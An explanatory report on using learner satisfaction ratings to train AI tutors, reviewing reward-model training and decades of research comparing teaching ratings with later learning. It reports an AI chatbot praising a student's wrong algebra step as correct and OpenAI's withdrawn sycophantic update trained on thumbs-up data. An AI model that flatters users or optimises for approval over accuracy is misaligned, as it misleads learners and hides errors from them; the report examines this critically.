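# Student satisfaction ratings as a training signal for AI tutors

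## Learner ratings and how they become a training signal

AI tutors are programs that help a learner with a subject or an exercise through conversation. Most recent ones run on a large language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text to write replies. Developers can cheaply collect satisfaction ratings, which are learners' scores for those replies, such as a thumbs-up, a number of stars or a survey answer on helpfulness. They can also use the ratings as a training signal, the measured quantity that they train the model to increase. Whether this would make a tutor teach better depends on how closely ratings follow learning, meaning what learners can later do without help.

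Suppose a pupil is stuck on the equation 20 − 4(x − 3) = 8 and asks two AI tutors for help. The answer-giving tutor expands the bracket to get 20 − 4x + 12 = 8, collects the numbers and finds x = 6, explaining each step. The hint-giving tutor is instructed to withhold the solution, so it asks her what −4 times −3 is. She had written −12, and she needs three more messages to find the mistake and reach 6 herself. She gives the worked solution a thumbs-up and the question a thumbs-down.

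AI Engineer, which holds a conference for software developers, published an account of a 2024 talk that included a real pair of conversations much like this one. The student had multiplied a bracket by −4 incorrectly. ChatGPT, OpenAI's general-purpose chatbot, praised the step as correct, while Khanmigo, the tutor of the education non-profit Khan Academy, flagged a mistake and asked a guiding question. One example doesn't show how often either system responds this way. But it shows that a tutor can fail by confirming a wrong step as well as by giving the answer away. Ratings are poorly suited to catching this second failure, because a student who is told that a wrong step was right has no reason to rate the reply lower.

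### Four measurements of one lesson

A researcher could take four different measurements when a pupil works on an equation with an AI tutor. The thumbs-up or thumbs-down she gives the tutor is a satisfaction rating. Her estimate of how likely she is to solve a similar equation next week is a judgement of learning, which psychologists usually collect as a percentage from 0 to 100. Solving the equation with the tutor available is assisted performance. Her score on a new equation a week later, without the tutor, is an unaided test score, and it is the closest of the four to a measure of learning.

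Measuring pupils' performance while they have help favours tutors that give answers, since a pupil who copies the answer gets the problem right. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) reviews decades of experiments in which performance during practice did not match learning. In one of them, Rohrer and Taylor (2007) taught people to find the volumes of four kinds of solid. Some participants did all four problems on one shape before moving to the next, and others did the same problems in a mixed order. Those who practised one shape at a time solved more problems during practice but fewer on a test a week later.

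Bjork helped formulate a theory in 1992 that would explain this. It separates how well knowledge is stored in memory (storage strength) from how easily a person can recall it at a given moment (retrieval strength), and it holds that practice adds less to storage strength when recall is easier. A worked solution on the screen makes the method easy to recall, so on this theory copying out its next line should teach little. Soderstrom and Bjork also found that, on the whole, physically guiding people through a movement reduces their errors in training, but unguided practice leads to better long-term retention. The experiments concern memory and motor skills, so their bearing on AI tutors is an inference. Withholding help doesn't always work either, because a pupil who never works out the sign of −4 times −3 will keep practising the mistake.

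Ratings and evidence of learning also differ in timing. A pupil can rate a reply within seconds, and the rating applies to that reply alone. A test of learning has to come later, because it is partly meant to detect forgetting, and by then the pupil has had dozens of other replies, as well as lessons from her teacher. Estonia's national AI programme is an example. According to Apolitical's *AI Leap*, a case study written partly with AI assistance, about 900 students tried the programme's learning app between October and December 2025. They liked being asked questions instead of being given answers, which is a reason not to assume that every learner would rate like the pupil above. The app became available nationally in late January 2026, and 7,700 students had activated accounts by March, but findings on whether it improves their learning were due only later in the year. The SCALE Initiative's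 *OpenAI launches Learning Lab to build evidence base for AI in education* reports OpenAI's own view that some of its research questions on learning may take years to answer.

### How ratings change a model

Preference training adjusts a language model to produce more of the replies that people rated or chose as better. Developers first collect judgements, which can be a thumbs up or thumbs down on one reply or a pairwise choice between two replies to the same message. Pairwise choices remove some of the noise, because a pupil who hates algebra may mark down every reply about it but can still say which of two she prefers.

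The developers then fit a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgements. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) describes the usual method, in which developers take pairs of replies, one chosen and one rejected, and adjust the reward model until it scores the chosen ones higher. The model can then give a single score to any text, including replies no one has rated. If learners preferred the full solution in 700 of 1,000 pairs like the pupil's, the reward model will tend to score full solutions above questions. It may do the same for French verbs if nothing in the data marks the difference. The paper lists, among the presumptions behind the method, that pairwise preferences are a suitable basis for human values. Developers who train a tutor on learners' choices also presume that the reply a learner prefers is the one that teaches.

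The last step is to adjust the tutor itself. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this for ChatGPT. Staff give the model a prompt, have it write responses, rate them according to the reward signals, and update the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. OpenAI combines several signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and says that their relative weights shape the resulting behaviour. No step involves checking whether the pupil can solve the next equation. If the pupil's preferences were the only signal, a tutor would offer full solutions more often and ask fewer questions after many rounds, even though nobody had instructed it to.

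Engagement, the observed use of a tutor, can become a training signal in the same way. Developers label replies by what users did next, so users don't have to rate anything. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) did this for social chatbots on the Chai Research platform, which people use for chitchat, not study. They derived labels automatically from users' interactions and fitted a reward model to them. The chatbot then drafted several replies, and the system rejected those the reward model scored low. In tests on groups of 10,000 new daily users, average conversation length rose by up to 70%, which the team translates into a rise of more than 30% in the share of users who came back. They planned to train the chatbot itself on the same scores next.

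A long conversation with a tutor is harder to interpret. The hint-giving tutor kept the pupil busy for several messages and the answer-giving tutor for one, so a developer who rewarded length would favour the hints in this case, while one who rewarded return visits might well favour the answers. Some conversations are also long because the pupil is lost.

### Standard deviation and correlation

Researchers who compare ratings with learning report most of their results in two units, one of which is the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how spread out the scores on a test are. If the average is 56, the SD is 10 and the scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of pupils score between 46 and 66. A tutor that lifts the average from 56 to 58 has an effect of 0.2 SD, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to above about 58% of it. On a test with an SD of 20, the same effect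 would be four points. Reporting effects in SDs lets researchers compare results from different tests.

Correlation, written r, is a number from −1 to 1 that shows how closely two measures rise and fall together. Suppose five tutors have average ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 stars, and their pupils' average unaided scores are 56, 52, 60, 54 and 58, in the same order. Then r is 0.3. Better-liked tutors do slightly better overall, but the tutor whose pupils score highest has three stars. If the scores are 58, 60, 54, 56 and 52 instead, r is −0.8, and better-liked tutors tend to do worse. An r of 0 means the two measures have no straight-line relation.

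Ratings and scores can correlate positively across pupils even if no tutor taught anybody anything, because pupils who are already good at algebra may rate every tutor highly and also score well. For training, the relevant comparison is between replies or tutors given to similar learners.

### Uninformative and misleading ratings

Ratings are uninformative if they bear no relation to learning, and misleading if learners give higher ratings to replies that teach them less. The five tutors' pupils score 56 on average, so a developer who picks the top-rated tutor when ratings are uninformative can expect a score of about 56, the same as from picking at random. Where r is −0.8, the top-rated tutor's pupils score 52, the lowest of the five and 0.4 SD below the average on a test with an SD of 10.

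Training on an uninformative rating therefore wastes effort and lets learning drift in no particular direction. With a misleading rating, each round of training harms learning while the developer's charts show steady improvement. More data would not help, because averaging doesn't remove an error that most learners share. Averaging does remove noise, so a developer with millions of ratings can use them even if their relation to learning is weak, as long as it is real.

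Judgements of learning, which are people's predictions of what they will later remember, can be fairly accurate, uninformative or misleading. Some early studies found that they predicted later recall fairly well. In an experiment by Koriat and colleagues (2004), people studied pairs of words and predicted how many they would remember on a test immediately, a day later or a week later, with a different group for each delay. The predictions were the same for all the delays, though actual recall fell steadily, so they were uninformative about forgetting. Benjamin and colleagues (1998) asked people easy general-knowledge questions and then had them predict which of their answers they would later recall. People were most confident about the answers that had come to mind fastest, but they recalled those less often. The ease of answering misled them, much as a smooth explanation can make people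 feel that they understand.

Satisfaction was a poor guide to learning in a study that the British Postal Service commissioned from Baddeley and Longman (1978). Postal workers learning to type postcodes retained the skill better if they spread their practice over more days. But they were less satisfied with their training than colleagues who practised intensively, because they felt they were falling behind, as they were during the training. Misjudging spaced practice seems to be common. Soderstrom and Bjork cite a survey in which 93% of undergraduates wrongly thought massed study more effective than spaced study.

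OpenAI says a thumbs-down in its feedback data usually means something went wrong. A pupil who marks down a garbled or irrelevant reply is giving useful information, but her rating becomes suspect when good teaching requires effort from her.

### What developers say they use

OpenAI has been the most open about ratings. In April 2025 it released an update that added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal, and soon withdrew it. It also compares models on thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns before a launch. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post on the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now weight long-term satisfaction heavily, which is still satisfaction rather than learning. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), it says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave having done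 what they came for, though it also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. A pupil with homework due in ten minutes may have come for the answer, so judging a tutor by whether pupils did what they came for could reward it even if they learned little.

ChatGPT's study mode, which guides students with questions and hints, launched with written instructions rather than special training. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) announced a plan to train the behaviour into the main models after "iteration and student feedback", but did not specify what form the feedback would take. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (March 2026) describes a system that measures how the model behaves, how learners respond and what cognitive outcomes follow over time, and is meant to help improve models. In a randomised trial with over 300 college students, those with access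 to study mode scored roughly 15% higher on a microeconomics exam than those using ordinary web search and videos, but in neuroscience the researchers could not detect a difference between the groups. OpenAI and its partners are studying the system with nearly 20,000 Estonian students over several months. The company has not reported training a model on the results.

Google's LearnLM Team (2024) took its training signal from people other than the learner. In *LearnLM*, the team began each training conversation with an instruction on how to teach and asked raters to label how well each reply followed it. The team then fitted a reward model to these labels and trained its tutor on the scores. The scores measure how well the tutor follows instructions, not satisfaction or learning, so the signal can be no better than the instructions. The team left these to teachers and developers because it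 found ideal tutoring too hard to define across subjects, ages and cultures. The evaluation also relied on expert opinion. Educators and specialists in teaching played learners, others compared the transcripts, and they preferred the tutor to the model it started from.

Khan Academy uses something closer to a test. In Khan Academy's *How Khan Academy Is Building a Better AI Tutor*, the main outcome of a series of product tests is whether a student gets the next problem right after tutoring. DiCerbo (2026), in *Kristen's Corner Winter 2026*, specifies that the student answers it without Khanmigo. The result arrives within minutes, which makes the measure far more practical than an exam. It has the same weakness as the measure in Rohrer and Taylor's experiment, where success on consecutive problems of the same type poorly predicted performance the following week. Khan Academy describes using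 it to judge changes to the product, which is different from training a model to raise it.

In *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained a tutor on the reactions of simulated students. A language model played the students, each with a hidden preference for either direct explanation or guiding questions, and each student's next message served as feedback on the tutor's last one. The tutor came to fit these preferences better. The researchers measured that fit, simulated satisfaction and factual errors, so their results don't show whether a student who prefers explanations learns more from getting them.

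Most companies that sell AI tutors publish little about their training signals, and outside groups have not supplied the missing information. Education Week's *New Project Identifies Strengths and Weaknesses* (2026) reports that several organisations rate such products for safety and security, but that little comprehensive information exists on how well the products support teaching and learning. The article covers a project by the non-profit Instruction Partners, which analysed 20 tools through interviews and through observation in 16 school systems.

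## Professors' ratings and exam scores in courses with many sections

Universities have collected student satisfaction ratings for decades, and researchers have long compared them with exam results. The ratings usually come from a student evaluation of teaching (SET), a questionnaire that students fill in during the last few weeks of a course, before they get their final grades. Students rate the teacher overall and often on particulars such as clarity, organisation and friendliness, typically on a five-point scale, and the university averages the answers for each class. According to *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness* (Uttl, White and Gonzalez, 2017), nearly all North American colleges and universities evaluate their teachers this way. Many use the averages in decisions on hiring, pay and promotion.

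The practice assumes that students learn more from teachers they rate highly. Its defenders argue that students can judge this well because they watch the teacher for a whole term and know how much they have learned. Critics reply that SETs mostly measure satisfaction, and that a student may be dissatisfied because of a low mark, a compulsory course or an accent she dislikes.

### One course taught in many sections

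Exam scores in history and chemistry can't show which teacher taught more, because the exams differ. Large introductory courses can avoid this problem by giving every section the same outline and final exam. A university may, for example, split first-year calculus into 20 sections, each a separate class with its own teacher. In a multisection study, researchers correlate the sections' average ratings with their average exam scores. A study of 20 sections therefore has 20 data points, however many students took part. Ideally, students rate their teachers before the exam, so that their results can't influence the ratings.

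Averaging by section keeps able students who rate generously from distorting the correlation, unless they cluster in certain sections. Randomly assigning students to sections would prevent such clustering, but universities rarely do it, so some researchers adjust for prior knowledge. They predict each student's exam score from earlier grades or a pretest, subtract the prediction from the actual score, and average the differences within each section. A student predicted to score 70 who scores 76 adds six points to her section's total.

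In 1990, Abrami, d'Apollonia and Cohen called multisection studies the strongest design for testing how well ratings predict the learning that teachers produce. Critics of student ratings have generally agreed, so the two sides have argued mainly about what those studies found.

### Cohen's review and Clayson's

Peter Cohen's *Student Ratings of Instruction and Student Achievement* (1981) was the first meta-analysis of multisection studies, combining the results of 41 studies covering 68 courses. On average, student achievement had a correlation of 0.43 with the overall rating of the instructor and 0.47 with the overall rating of the course. About 18% of the variation in achievement (0.43 squared) goes along with the instructor's rating. Ratings of the teacher's skill and of the course's structure correlated with achievement about as strongly, and other specific ratings less strongly.

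Cohen found larger correlations where students already knew their final grades when they rated the teacher, which may mean that some gave higher ratings in return for good marks. He also found larger correlations where an outside evaluator marked the exams, which is evidence against the suspicion that popular teachers simply mark generously. He concluded that the results gave "strong support for the validity of student ratings". Reviewers and handbooks for new lecturers repeated his finding for three decades. In 1989 Feldman reanalysed largely the same studies for 31 specific qualities of teaching and found the highest correlation, 0.57, for preparation and organisation.

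In *Student Evaluations Of Teaching*, Clayson (2009) found a small average relationship between ratings and learning. Across 42 studies, the average correlation was 0.33 when he counted every study equally, but only 0.13 when he weighted them by their number of sections. The relationship did not hold for all teachers, disciplines or levels of instruction, and it became weaker the more objectively researchers measured learning. A university blog post, *Summary of Course Evaluation Research Meta-analysis*, also reports from his review that ratings were higher in courses that gave higher grades and lower in more rigorous ones.

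Clayson's weighted average of 0.13 is too low, though, as Uttl and colleagues point out. He entered Cohen's entire meta-analysis as if it were one study with 35 sections, when the studies behind it had hundreds between them. His figures still showed that small studies had found much larger correlations than big ones.

Wright and Jenkins-Guarnieri (2011) pooled nine earlier meta-analyses of SETs, covering 193 studies, and found a small-to-medium overall effect. Pooling reviews can't remove a bias they share, so this result doesn't settle whether Cohen's average was too high.

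### How small studies can raise an average

With only five sections, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant, which by the usual convention means that chance alone would produce one that strong less than 5% of the time. With 100 sections, about 0.20 is enough. Journals are more likely to publish significant results, a tendency known as publication bias, so the published small studies will tend to be those that happened to find very large correlations.

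As an invented example, suppose ratings and learning are unrelated, and ten teams each study a course with 8 sections. By chance, they find correlations of 0.72, 0.45, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05, −0.05, −0.15, −0.30, −0.45 and −0.72, which average zero. An eleventh team studies 120 sections and finds 0.02. The three small teams with the highest correlations publish their results and the other seven don't, while the large team publishes because its study cost a lot. A reviewer who gives the four published studies equal weight gets an average of 0.37. A reviewer who weights each study by its number of sections gets 0.10, which is closer to the truth but still too high because it includes the three studies whose correlations were high by chance.

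The reviewer can't see the seven missing studies, but she can see the gap they leave by plotting each correlation against the size of its study. The points should form a symmetrical funnel, wide among the small studies and narrow among the large ones. Here the wide end has no points on its lower side, where small studies with low correlations would appear. Statisticians call this tendency of small studies to give larger results a small-study effect.

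### The reanalysis by Uttl, White and Gonzalez

Cohen's article did not list the correlation from each study or the number of sections behind it. Uttl and colleagues obtained a microfilm of his 1980 dissertation, found the correlations in an appendix, and went back to the original reports for the numbers of sections. More than a third of the studies had ten sections or fewer, and some had only five, but Cohen had given every study equal weight. Uttl and colleagues also removed a few studies that did not meet Cohen's own criteria for inclusion, including two on military training and one that measured learning by how much students thought they had learned.

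Reviewers of Cohen's article worried that the correlations depended on the number of sections, and he answered that they did not. He noted that small studies gave more extreme correlations in either direction, but he still weighted all studies equally.

Uttl and colleagues then corrected for the small-study effect in several ways. One was to use only studies with at least 30 sections. Another, trim-and-fill, estimates how many studies are missing from the thin side of the funnel and adds them back. The most elaborate, limit meta-analysis, fits a line relating studies' precision to their results and uses it to estimate the result of an infinitely large study. They applied these methods to the earlier reviews' data and to a new collection of 97 studies from 51 articles. To build this collection, they searched four databases up to January 2016 and accepted only studies with a common rating form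 and an objective measure of learning.

| Data | Studies | Average, larger studies weighted more | Only studies with 30 or more sections | Estimate for an infinitely large study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen, instructor rating | 62 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Cohen, course rating | 21 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Feldman, preparation and organisation | 26 | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Clayson, instructor rating | 40 | 0.29 | −0.02 | 0.06 |
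| New collection, instructor rating | 97 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| New collection, prior knowledge controlled | 34 | 0.16 | 0.08 | −0.06 |

Correcting for small studies lowers all six estimates. Cohen's instructor rating is then the highest, at 0.27, which corresponds to about 7% of the variation instead of 18%. Before this correction, studies in the new collection that controlled for prior knowledge had an average correlation of 0.12, compared with 0.30 for those that did not, which suggests that part of the older correlation came from sections with stronger students.

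Uttl and colleagues conclude that students do not learn more from highly rated professors, but their figures support a slightly weaker claim. The estimated correlation across all 97 studies is 0.12, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 0.03 to 0.21, which excludes zero. For the 34 studies that controlled for prior knowledge, the estimate is −0.06, with an interval of −0.17 to 0.07. The finding of no relation therefore depends on both controlling for prior knowledge and correcting for small-study effects. Without the small-study correction, the 34 studies average 0.16. Leaving out two studies with extreme negative correlations raises this to 0.20, with an interval that also excludes zero. All of these estimates are well below 0.43.

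The large studies disagree, which a single average doesn't show. The five largest in the new collection had correlations of 0.04 (190 sections), −0.26 (119), −0.09 (85), 0.21 (82) and 0.29 (75). Results from the 34 studies with controls also vary more than chance would produce. Perhaps students recognise effective teaching in some courses and not in others, as Clayson's finding about disciplines and levels would imply.

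Publication bias may not be the only reason small studies gave higher correlations. Most of the correlations in the earlier reviews were not statistically significant, so journals clearly did publish many nonsignificant results. The small studies also tend to be older, and later studies come more often from economics and business departments, where courses, students and rating forms may differ. But some of the small studies' results are hard to believe whatever the explanation. Three of the 97 studies, with 5, 5 and 8 sections, reported correlations of 0.92, 0.89 and 0.91. Ratings and exam scores are both imperfect measurements, so they would rarely agree this closely except by luck.

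### Researchers with a stake in ratings

Uttl, Cnudde and White (2019), in *Conflict of interest explains the size of student evaluation of teaching*, looked for conflicts of interest among the researchers who had done the 97 studies. Several had founded or worked for companies or non-profit organisations that sell rating forms to universities. Others ran a university's teaching-evaluation unit, or held posts such as dean or department chair in which they would use ratings to judge staff. The articles rarely declared these ties. Two coders searched for them in each article, in its authors' other publications within five years, and in their CVs, and the coders agreed almost perfectly.

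The 15 studies with an author tied to an organisation that sold ratings had an average correlation of 0.57. The average was 0.33 for 24 studies by administrators, 0.25 for 12 from evaluation units, and 0.06 (interval −0.04 to 0.16) for the 43 with no known tie.

The study can't show that the ties caused this striking gradient. The 15 commercial studies come from only three lead authors, and seven come from a single 1977 article. They had about 11 sections on average, against about 23 for the rest, so a small-study effect alone would raise their correlations. All 15 also date from 1980 or earlier, and correlations from that period averaged 0.31, against 0.06 in later studies, whoever did them. The researchers acknowledge that ties, small samples and early dates go together, and they did not estimate the effect of one while holding the others fixed. A company's form might also be better than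 one a department made itself. The coding also left out a possible bias in the other direction, since most professors without ties are themselves rated by students and some would be glad to see the ratings discredited.

The reviewers' ties to student evaluations of teaching (SETs) matter mainly to how the findings spread. Two known proponents of SETs co-supervised Cohen's dissertation, and by 1981 he was an assistant director of Dartmouth College's instructional services office. Benton, who co-wrote a 2012 review that endorsed the multisection evidence, worked for the IDEA Center, a non-profit that sells a rating form. These ties don't make their arguments wrong, but readers of the reviews could not easily have known about them.

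### The case for keeping ratings

Benton has also defended ratings since the reanalysis appeared. In *Judging the Credibility of Quantitative Student Ratings of Instruction Research* (2019), he and Li set out criteria for judging studies that reach the press and apply them to several critical ones. Their most relevant complaint is that a study of bias against female teachers at a French and an American university offered no evidence that its French rating form or its final exam measured anything consistently. If an exam's reliability is unknown, a reader can't tell whether its weak correlation with ratings reflects poor judgement by students or a poor exam.

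The same complaint would be valid against a multisection study, because unreliable measurements weaken the observed correlation. It is roughly the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, where reliability is the share of the differences between sections that is real and not due to chance.

Similar teachers make this worse. Sections of one course share a syllabus and an exam, and assistants with similar training often teach them, so the real differences in teaching may be small. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that teachers differ in their effect on exam scores by 0.1 standard deviations and that each section has 30 students. Section averages would then differ by about 0.18 standard deviations just because some sections got stronger students by chance. Only about 23% of the variation in section scores would come from the teachers.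 If the ratings have a reliability of 0.8 and their true correlation with teaching effect is 0.30, the study will on average find a correlation of about 0.13. That is close to the estimate of 0.12 for all 97 studies.

So a weak observed correlation is compatible with a real relation of moderate size. This argument applies less well to the 34 studies that controlled for prior knowledge, because the control removes some of the chance differences between sections, and their estimate is even lower. It also doesn't justify returning to Cohen's 0.43, which came from equally noisy data. Separately, having few sections per course makes each study imprecise. Imprecision alone would not bias the average, and a reviewer can largely overcome it by combining enough studies, as long as the unsuccessful ones are available.

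Other arguments for student ratings don't depend on exam scores. Ratings are inexpensive to collect, they give students a say, and students are the only people who see all of a course's classes. Students can report that a teacher cancels lectures or can't be heard, regardless of how much they learned. Uttl and colleagues accept that nobody objects to teachers using ratings as feedback for themselves. The dispute is over using ratings in decisions about teachers' jobs.

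Abrami and d'Apollonia offered a more ambitious defence in 1999. They argued that standards that are too high can harm learning as much as standards that are too low, and that ratings help to identify teachers who strike the balance. Uttl and colleagues object that this lets students set the standard, which may be too low for the next course or for a career. The defence also needs evidence that students give the highest ratings to teachers whose standards help them learn most. A positive correlation between ratings and exam scores in multisection studies would have been that evidence, but little of the correlation remains once the researchers correct for small studies and prior knowledge.

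### The dispute in the 2020s

*An overview of research on use of student surveys to evaluate teaching* (Ward, 2021), a review for the University of Kansas, reported that researchers had reached widely varied conclusions. The newer work leans towards critics of the ratings. *Student evaluations of teaching do not reflect student learning* (Gilbert and Gilbert, 2025) reaches the conclusion in its title, but the study is observational and can't rule out every difference between classes. In *Student Evaluations of Teaching Fail to Predict Learning*, Sangwa and Nsabiyumva (2025) claim to have combined 89 studies and found a correlation of 0.04 between ratings and students' subsequent performance (interval −0.03 to 0.10). Their preprint has not been peer reviewed, so it is weak evidence until others have checked its methods.

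Defenders of the ratings have mostly responded by questioning the quality of critical studies. Benton and Li's criteria are useful for that, but they don't provide a new average to compare with the reanalysis. The multisection studies now support at most a weak relation between ratings and exam scores, which may be zero after controlling for prior knowledge. They give no good reason to think that better-liked teachers of the same course generally teach worse. As a training signal, the ratings look close to uninformative, but professors differ too much from AI tutors to apply the figure directly to them.

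Some universities have changed how they use the ratings. In 2018 an arbitrator ordered Ryerson University in Toronto to stop using its survey results to measure teaching effectiveness in promotion and tenure decisions. The University of Waterloo still surveys its students but treats the answers as students' perceptions, within a broader assessment of teaching. The university's *An analysis of Winter 2024 SCP survey responses* covers 47,737 responses on 2,440 section-instructor pairs. Most answers were "agree" or "strongly agree", which makes it hard to distinguish good teachers from very good ones. Class size was the characteristic most consistently associated with the ratings.

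## Professors' ratings and how their students did in later courses

The multisection studies compare ratings with scores on an exam at the end of the same course. Teachers often know roughly what will be on that exam and can drill students for it, so calculus students may score well and still be unable to use calculus in a physics course a year later. Grades in later courses are a better test of lasting learning.

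Later grades are hard to interpret because most students choose their own courses and teachers. If the students who understood least drop the subject, a poor teacher's remaining students may do well in the next course. The cleanest evidence comes from the few universities that assign students to teachers at random and then require everyone to take the next course.

### Where students can't choose their teachers

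Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, studied 10,534 students at the US Air Force Academy between 2000 and 2007, in 2,820 sections taught by 421 professors. The registrar spreads women and recruited athletes evenly across the sections of each core course and otherwise assigns students at random. Carrell and West checked this by comparing the entry scores of each section with those of 10,000 simulated ones. Only 4 of their 160 tests suggested that assignment wasn't random, when about 8 would be expected to do so by chance.

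They concentrated on introductory calculus because professors there have almost no way to grade their own students generously. All sections share a syllabus and an exam, and no professor sets separate quizzes. Each professor marks one exam question for every student in the course. All students, including humanities majors, then have to take courses that build on calculus, such as physics, statistics and aeronautics.

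*Evaluating students' evaluations of professors* (Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari, 2011) used a similar arrangement at Bocconi University, a private university in Milan that teaches economics, management and law. Students who entered in 1998 were randomly assigned to a new class for each compulsory course. Management students, the largest group, usually filled 8 to 10 classes per course, while the smaller programmes rarely had more than two. Classes within a programme had the same syllabus and exam questions. Teachers marked their own students' papers, so grades in a teacher's course could reflect generous marking, but other teachers marked most of the later work. Bocconi's students enter an ordinary job market, whereas Air Force cadets owe five years of military service.

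### A professor's effect on this course and the next

Carrell and West estimated how far each calculus professor's students scored above or below what their entry scores and backgrounds predicted, both in calculus and in the later courses that require it. A professor one SD better than average raised calculus scores by 0.05 SD, or about 0.6% of the final mark. Professors' effects on later scores varied by about the same amount.

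If high exam scores reflected lasting knowledge, professors with a large effect on current scores would tend to have a large effect on later ones. Carrell and West write the later effect as ρ times the current effect, plus a part that the calculus exam doesn't measure, which they call deep learning. If students kept half of what a professor had added to their calculus scores, ρ would be 0.5. To estimate ρ, they divided the covariance of the two effects, which measures how much they vary together, by the variance of the current effect. This gave −0.0004 ÷ 0.0028, or −0.14. Two studies of schoolteachers found that about 20% and 50% of a teacher's effect on test scores lasted into the following year.

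The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for the covariance from −0.0051 to 0.0043, so some of the gain may have lasted. Calculus professors did affect later grades in these data, but there is no sign that the professors who raised exam scores were the ones who helped most later on.

### Ratings and the two effects

Carrell and West then compared both effects with professors' average ratings on six questions from the student questionnaire. The table shows how much larger or smaller a professor's effect was for each extra point of rating, measured in SDs of the professors' effects.

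| Question on the form | Effect on calculus grades | Effect on later grades |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, well-organised instruction | 0.51 | −0.46 |
| Value of the questions and problems raised | 0.70 | −0.59 |
| Knowledge of the material | 0.56 | −0.44 |
| The course as a whole | 0.49 | −0.39 |
| Amount the student learned | 0.59 | −0.47 |
| Effectiveness in helping the student learn | 0.54 | −0.45 |

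Better-rated professors produced higher grades in calculus but lower grades in later courses. The question on how much students had learned, a kind of judgement of learning, predicted later grades no better than the other questions did. All six positive figures are significant at the 5% level, but only three of the negative ones are, and the other three are significant only at the 10% level. The six rows are less independent than they look, since the same students answered all the questions.

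Professors rated one point higher on the last question had effects on grades in later courses that were 0.45 SD lower on average. One SD of professors' effects equals 0.05 SD of student grades, so each student loses about 0.02 SD. That is a small loss for any one student, but a university that promoted professors by their ratings would be selecting slightly in the wrong direction.

Carrell and West also ranked the professors. Ratings had a rank correlation of 0.36 with professors' effects on calculus grades and −0.31 with their effects on later grades. The professor who ranked last for later grades was sixth best in ratings and seventh best in calculus results. But a single professor's rank is partly luck, even though Carrell and West's method allows for chance by pulling uncertain estimates towards zero. A typical professor taught about 140 students, whose average score would vary by about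 0.07 SD through chance alone, even after adjusting for their backgrounds. That is more than the 0.05 SD by which professors really differ.

The negative relation between professors' ratings and their students' results in later courses may also be specific to calculus. In the abstract of a 2008 version covering all subjects, Carrell and West make the weaker claim that ratings are "poor predictors" of later achievement. Their evidence suggests that, as a training signal, ratings would have been misleading in calculus and perhaps uninformative in general.

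At Bocconi, Braga and colleagues found the same pattern in a wider range of subjects. Teachers whose students did better in later courses got worse ratings, and teachers whose students got high grades on the current exam got better ones. Students assigned to the most effective teacher later scored about 0.23 SD higher than those assigned to the least effective, a gap the researchers estimate is worth about 14 euros a month in starting pay. Another 2011 version of the paper reports the gap as 0.43 SD, so its size is uncertain. Their 2014 article still reports a negative correlation between effectiveness and ratings.

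### Students' ability and the cost of effort

Braga and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which students rate a course by what they gained in grades and learning minus the burden of the effort, which is greater for weaker students. As an invented example, suppose a demanding teacher's course gives an able student a gain of 3 units and a weaker student 2, and we subtract 1 and 3 for their effort. An easy teacher's course gives each of them 1 unit, and we subtract 0.5 and 1. The able student is better off with the demanding teacher (2 against 0.5). The weaker student also gains more from the demanding teacher, but is worse off once effort is subtracted (−1 against 0), and so gives her the lower rating.

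The model predicts that ratings will follow teaching quality more closely in classes with more able students. Braga and colleagues found this when they used scores on the university's admission test to measure ability. A report carried by the public radio station WUTC (2014) made the stronger claim that classes full of highly skilled students gave highly skilled teachers high marks. Another possible explanation for the result is that able students are better at recognising good teaching, however hard they find the work.

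Braga and colleagues also found that students gave lower ratings when they filled in the forms on cold and rainy days, although the forms asked about the whole course and students completed them before that day's lecture. This suggests that mood affects ratings, but it doesn't show that dislike of effort does. If the effort explanation is right, ratings are least trustworthy from weaker students, who usually need good teaching most.

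### Lenient grading at the US Naval Academy

The largest later study with random assignment, *Fear and Loathing in the Classroom* (Insler, McQuoid and colleagues, 2021), has results that partly conflict with Carrell and West's. It used the records of 23,023 students at the US Naval Academy from 1997 to 2017. New students there can't choose their instructors and must complete two-course sequences in subjects such as calculus, chemistry and physics. In those three subjects, a coordinator writes the final exam and a committee marks it, while the instructor decides much of the overall course grade. The researchers could therefore separate an instructor's effect on exam scores from leniency, the tendency to give higher course grades than the exam results would justify.

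Instructors who raised exam scores also raised grades in the next course, the opposite of the pattern at the Air Force Academy. In the researchers' preferred model, a first instructor one standard deviation better at raising exam scores raised the next course grade by about 0.03 on a four-point scale, while one who was one standard deviation more lenient lowered it by about 0.06.

The second figure probably exaggerates the harm, because the model compares students who got the same grade in the first course. If one student gets a B in calculus from a strict instructor and another gets a B from a lenient one, the second student probably knows less calculus. She will tend to do worse in the next course even if both instructors taught equally well. In a simpler version of the model, without the controls for first-course grade and other differences between students, the loss from leniency is about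 0.02, which is still statistically significant.

Insler and colleagues took their ratings from RateMyProfessors, a public website where students score instructors on overall quality and difficulty. The site had ratings for 321 of the 686 instructors, about 13 each. Students choose whether to post, and they may do so after finding out how well the course prepared them for the next one. Other research has found that these ratings correlate above 0.60 with official university evaluations.

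Students of instructors with higher overall ratings got slightly lower grades in their next course. Higher-rated instructors also tended to be easier (the correlation between overall rating and difficulty was −0.6). When the researchers held difficulty constant, students of higher-rated instructors did slightly better in the next course. Difficulty had an effect about four times as large as that of the overall rating.

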